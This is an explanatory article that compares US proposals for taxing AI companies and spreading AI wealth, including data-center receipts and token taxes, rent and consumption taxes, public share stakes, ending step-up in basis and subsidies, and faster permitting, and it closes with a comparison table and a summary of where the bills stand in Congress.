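Voters were more willing to support taxes on high incomes. Californians extended a higher rate on incomes above $371,000, Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for people with higher incomes. Taxes like these would collect a lot from an Anthropic engineer in the year she receives her shares, but almost nothing from a founder who keeps his shares.

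## Could any policy serve both aims?

City Journal wants AI to spread quickly, and Warren wants the public to share the wealth it creates. A policy would serve both aims if it did little to slow AI's spread, raised more money as AI profits grew, and fell on the few people who own most of the shares. A one-cent electricity tax would hardly slow AI, but it depends on power use, not profit, and would take almost nothing from a founder's fortune. It might not help displaced workers either, since the U.S. House bill from Salinas would divide the revenue equally among land conservation, affordable housing, toxic-waste cleanup, highways and loan guarantees for energy technology.

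### Wyden's tax on data-center receipts

Senator Wyden would end several federal tax breaks for new data centers and charge their operators a percentage of gross receipts (total sales before costs). The breaks include expensing, research credits and opportunity zones, which reduce capital gains tax on investments in poorer areas. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff set out the plan on August 6 and described the rate only as "low single-digit." On October 23 Wyden released draft bill text and said the tax would fund help for workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

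A company that rents out computing has sales the government can tax, but Google doesn't bill itself for running Gemini. For the largest operators, the staff would therefore calculate a minimum from part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The operator would owe tax on this minimum or its actual receipts, whichever was larger. Small local operators would generally be exempt, and most companies would owe less on data centers containing equipment from before 2024.

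At a rate of 3 percent, the one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model would owe $255 million a year if its receipts just covered the $8.5 billion annual cost of owning and running it. An electricity tax would have to be about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to collect as much. Losing expensing would raise the cost of compute by roughly another 1.4 percent, for a total increase of about 4.5 percent.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a small tax on receipts can be a large tax on profit. A 4 percent rate takes 40 percent of the profit of a company that keeps 10 cents of each dollar it receives. If the company keeps 2 cents, the tax is twice its profit. Wyden's staff reply that demand is overwhelming, with the largest cloud companies due to spend about $700 billion on data centers this year. That reply is convincing for Google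 but not for indebted operators that are still looking for tenants.

Ending expensing would also raise less than it first appears to. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed ending it for AI data centers in the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), with an exception for buildings that meet a high environmental standard. Lautz and colleagues estimate that his bill would bring in $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, because companies would take the same deductions later. They put the ten-year total at $29.9 billion. They also expect the economy to be less than 0.05 percent smaller in the long run, a small effect, although they call the proposal a threat in their title.

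Wyden's plan would slow AI slightly, and its revenue would grow with the industry. But for data centers that a company uses itself, the tax would depend on the cost of computing. If Google's AI profits doubled while its computing costs stayed the same, the minimum would not change. Shareholders would bear only the part of the tax that their companies couldn't pass on.

### Casar's tax on tokens

On August 6, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would tax AI sales. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or lower, as it is now, and would rise with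 unemployment.

Casar uses two measures so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining a token. For a company with $100 million of AI revenue, the token measure would matter only if its tokens were worth more than $150 million, which might happen if it sold them at a steep discount.

A new Work Protection Administration would spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). At the starting rate of 3 percent, paying one million people $15 an hour would require more than $1 trillion of taxable AI sales a year. The program therefore depends on the higher rates that would apply when unemployment rose.

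At the starting rate, a firm that spends $1,000 a month on AI would pay at most about $30 more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models.

When the New York Times asked Casar why he wouldn't tax profits instead of a business input, he answered that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI (TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*). According to Common Dreams, he had argued in May that his tax would work even if employers fired workers before AI companies made any profit. The point about profits is strong, because several leading developers pay no corporate income tax. The link to unemployment is weaker, because in an ordinary recession the tax rate would rise on firms that use AI just as they were struggling, even if AI had caused none of the job losses.

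A company that runs an open model itself would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so officials would have to work out why it had adopted AI. Economists have raised the same problem with robot taxes.

The tax would do little about ownership, since customers would probably bear much of it. According to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*, excise taxes are more evenly distributed than income taxes, or even regressive, meaning they take a larger share of low incomes than of high ones.

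### A tax on final consumption

Gordon and Patel call a broad consumption tax a "perennial favorite" of public finance economists. Most rich countries collect one as a value-added tax, which businesses pay in stages. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company that sells an accountant $100 of computing charges her $10 of tax. She then charges a household $500 for preparing its tax return, plus $50 of tax. She subtracts the $10 she has already paid and sends the government $40. The government collects $50 in all, which is 10 percent of the household's $500 purchase. The accountant's computing costs her nothing extra, so City Journal's objection to taxing infrastructure hardly applies.

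A poor household spends nearly all its income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of its income than of a rich household's. Governments can offset this by sending every household an equal payment. Under a 10 percent tax, a household that spends $40,000 a year pays $4,000, and one that spends $200,000 pays $20,000. Sending every household $4,000 would leave the first no worse off, but it would use up much of the revenue.

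Michel wants Congress to reform existing taxes so that they tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them. But most of a great fortune goes unspent for decades. An Anthropic founder worth $20 billion who spent $50 million a year would pay $5 million a year under a 10 percent consumption tax, compared with $589 million under Warren's wealth tax. The consumption tax would reduce what his whole fortune could buy by about 9 percent, but he would keep all the power his shares give him.

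### A tax on economic rent

A rent tax would exempt the return investors need. If that return were 10 percent a year, a company that invested $100 billion and earned $25 billion would owe tax on $15 billion, and a 40 percent rate would raise $6 billion.

Such a tax would also affect founders who never sell their shares, because shares are worth less when the government takes more of a company's future profit. If all of a company's value came from expected rent, raising the tax on rent from 21 to 31 percent would reduce that value by about 13 percent. A founder's $20 billion stake in such a company would lose about $2.5 billion without anyone having to appraise it. Pension funds that held the shares would lose the same percentage.

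Gordon and Patel agree that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, but they warn that windfalls are hard to capture and that serious revenue may be years away. A windfall is especially hard to tell from the reward for a risky bet. If ten AI startups each spend $1 billion, nine fail and one earns back $12 billion, investors as a group make $2 billion. A 40 percent tax on the winner's $11 billion gain takes $4.4 billion, leaving the group with a $2.4 billion loss.

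The government can avoid this by sharing losses at the same rate. It would pay the nine failures $3.6 billion in total, and investors would still make $1.2 billion. Letting companies carry losses forward to later years is more common, but it doesn't help a startup that has closed. Few politicians would want to send checks to failed AI companies, so Congress might well pass a rent tax without the loss sharing that protects investment.

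Lautz and colleagues think existing taxes are likely to capture any exceptional returns. The corporate tax takes 21 percent of them if the company has no losses to deduct. Whether 21 percent is enough is mainly a question of fairness, because a well-designed tax on only those returns would do little economic harm at a higher rate.

### Public shares in AI companies

*Sharing the Algorithm*, a paper by law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposes a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued shares instead of cash. For the public to own half of a company with 100 shares, the company would issue another 100, reducing a founder's 2 percent stake to 1 percent. A public trust would hold and vote the new shares.

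Senator Bernie Sanders adopted the idea on June 18 in his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take 50 percent of each company's shares. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales, including suppliers of computing infrastructure, and would require them to separate any other lines of business (PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*). Sanders estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Center Square. Those payments would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of the fund. Companies that make no profit rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay out that much.

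Critics told The Center Square that the plan would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. An investor who expects the government to take half of a successful company needs that company to be worth twice as much to earn the same return. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that any forecast about investment is speculative and that AI is probably lucrative enough to withstand the tax. Their reply is unconvincing for a 50 percent tax, because anyone funding the next startup would wonder whether the government would really impose it only once.

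A small stake would serve both aims much better. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that a 2 percent stake in every company listed in the United States would create a trillion-dollar fund. A company would need to be worth only about 2 percent more for an investor to break even, and the tax would not single out AI.

Public ownership would also affect who controls AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as wanting Americans to "have the ability to slow it down," which is what City Journal fears. A government that owned half the industry would also profit from high AI prices and might lose interest in competition. Sanders would give the shares to an independent bipartisan commission modeled on the Federal Reserve, which could limit political interference, but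 the commission would still have a reason to protect the fund's value.

Owners would probably sue, arguing that the government was taking property without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports collecting taxes in something other than cash, but it does little to justify a tax that takes half a company.

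OpenAI's Sam Altman has told Sanders that he agrees in principle with some public ownership, but not 50 percent. Altman and President Trump have since indicated that the administration is working on a voluntary arrangement. A company that gives up shares willingly has less reason to cut investment. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect nonvoting stakes and private deals in which companies trade shares for lighter regulation.

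### Broad rules that single out no industry

The Tax Foundation would tax AI companies like any other business. Bunn and Muresianu want simple rules, low rates and broad tax bases, with no special breaks for data centers and no special taxes on them. If AI companies prosper, existing taxes on profits, property and capital gains should bring in more. They cite Loudoun County in northern Virginia, which lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because data centers pay so much property tax.

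Bunn and Muresianu apply the same principle to spending. The federal program for workers displaced by trade reached few of those eligible, mainly because it is hard to show that trade policy caused a particular layoff. It is just as hard to show that AI caused one, so Bunn and Muresianu would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead. Warren co-sponsors a bill that Wyden released in October to do that, with longer benefits during downturns and coverage for gig workers. The same bill would create a separate program for workers displaced by AI, which could also have trouble establishing what caused a layoff.

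Existing taxes still miss the gains on shares that an owner keeps until death, because a rule known as step-up in basis treats his heirs as if they had bought the shares at their price when he died. If a founder dies with shares that cost him almost nothing and are worth $20 billion, his heirs can sell them the next day and owe no capital gains tax. Without the rule, they would owe about $4.8 billion at the top rate of 23.8 percent. The estate tax may still apply, although wealthy families have many ways to reduce it.

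Ending step-up would treat every industry alike, which fits the principle Bunn and Muresianu defend. Gordon and Patel list it among the ways to tax capital better. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, also wants to tax AI wealth as it grows or when it passes to heirs, according to Leddy. Ending step-up would probably discourage few people from starting companies, because the tax would fall on their heirs many years from now. That delay also means it would raise little from AI founders soon.

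Taxing capital better could raise far more than a narrow AI tax. Gordon and Patel describe projections in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP today to 126 percent by 2056, even in the most optimistic AI scenario. If AI shifted income from workers to owners and Congress taxed the owners' gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level.

### Ending subsidies

Michel opposes both taxing and subsidizing AI. He wants to repeal the energy tax credits that help pay for data centers' power, federal grants for chip factories, and the cash grants and property tax reductions that some states offer. Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, predicts that companies would build the data centers anyway. On the left, the AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* also calls for an end to federal tax breaks.

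Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). That is more than Salinas expects to raise from the whole country. A dispute over the exemption delayed Virginia's budget for months. Lawmakers eventually kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, capped at $600 million a year for two years (Particle News' *Virginia Democrats strike deal to temporarily tax data center power*).

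Warren's idea therefore already has a state-level test, at almost the same rate as Salinas's. An industry group warned that the tax could deter investment and jobs, but ending the sales tax exemption would have cost operators more. Servers make up about 60 percent of the cost of compute, so northern Virginia's 6 percent sales tax would raise that cost by about 3.6 percent, roughly four times as much as the electricity tax.

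TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) suggests that other states could copy Virginia by exempting investment and charging for the harm a site causes once it is running. The exemption follows the principle that a sales tax works best when businesses don't pay it on their equipment. But an exemption only for data centers still favors them over a factory that has to pay.

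Lincicome's prediction is more convincing for the country than for any one state. If Virginia alone ended its tax breaks, a company could build in Ohio. States would all save money if they ended them together, but each has a reason to keep offering a little more than its neighbors. The savings would shrink if construction slowed, even if AI profits kept rising. Ending the subsidies would also barely reduce existing fortunes.

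### Faster permits

Faster permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centers would help City Journal's aim most. Connecting a finished one-gigawatt site to the grid four days sooner would save its owner more than a one-cent electricity tax would cost in a year. The saving is much smaller if the delay comes before the owner has bought chips, but the owner might still gladly accept a small tax in exchange for a reliable timetable.

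Opponents of faster permitting worry that communities would lose the chance to object to noise, pollution and heavy water use. Supporters can reply that slow permits also delay the power plants that would lower household bills. Congress could set deadlines for decisions without weakening the standards projects must meet. But permitting reform raises no money directly, and the companies that build first would gain most from it.

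*Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate* (2026), a Republican consultant's article in the *Washington Examiner*, proposes a similar program and adds lower corporate tax rates and small nuclear reactors. The consultant rejects both Sanders's fund and Trump's, but he also warns against an AI industry run by "a tiny corporate oligarchy," a fear he shares with Warren. To prevent that, he would remove rules that large companies can afford to follow and startups can't.

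### How the options compare

| Policy | Would it slow AI's spread? | Would it raise more as AI profits grow? | Would it reach concentrated ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's plan | Slightly | Partly; it follows sales and computing costs | Only indirectly |
| Casar's token tax | Slightly at first, more if unemployment rose | Yes, through AI sales | Very little |
| Final consumption tax | Barely | Only when owners spend their gains | Weakly |
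| Rent tax | Little, if the government shares losses | Yes | Yes, through share prices |
| Sanders's 50% stake | Probably a lot | Yes | Yes, more than any other option |
| 2% stake in all listed companies | Barely | Yes | Slightly |
| Existing taxes with no special rules | No | Yes, once companies profit or owners sell | Misses owners who never sell |
| The same, with gains taxed at death | Barely | Yes, but with a long delay | Yes, eventually |
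| Ending subsidies | Slightly | No | No |
| Faster permits | No, it would speed it up | Only through existing taxes | No |

A rent tax comes closest to meeting both aims on its own, but only if Congress is willing to share losses. A package could do better by combining faster permits, which would help AI spread, with a rent tax and an end to step-up, which would collect more from those who profit most. Neither tax change would do much to discourage building an ordinary data center.

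### Where left and right agree

The two sides agree on ending tax breaks but disagree about what counts as one. Wyden, Warner and the AI Now Institute include expensing, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supports Wyden on this. Michel and the Tax Foundation regard expensing as the normal treatment of a business cost. The two sides can agree more easily on opportunity zones, cash grants and property tax reductions.

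Both parties are divided over a tax. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" in an interview with Roll Call, while his colleague Mike Rounds fears it would help China. Trump has said that AI companies should give "something back to the public," according to Michel. In August, NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted about half a dozen competing plans among Democrats. Casar wants to use the money to create jobs and calls a small basic income for everyone "dystopic," while Sanders would send people cash.

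There is more agreement on electricity bills. In September the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the power costs they cause (News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026)). A Senate Democrat then blocked the bill, saying it didn't go far enough, and proposed an alternative (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026)).

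### Where the proposals stand in Congress

As of early December 2026, none of these AI taxes is law. Sanders, Warner, Casar and Salinas have introduced bills, while Wyden has released his data-center tax as a discussion draft. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Trump's veto is still the main obstacle to a tax on AI after the midterm elections. A Senate majority can avoid a filibuster by passing a tax through budget reconciliation, but Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The tax therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes. A voluntary public stake would be easier to achieve than Sanders's version because Trump is interested in it and companies could agree to it without a new tax.

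Permitting reform has advanced further than the proposed taxes. According to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026), the Senate was debating a bipartisan permitting bill on November 19 when Republicans blocked a vote on Wyden's amendment to ban data centers on public land.
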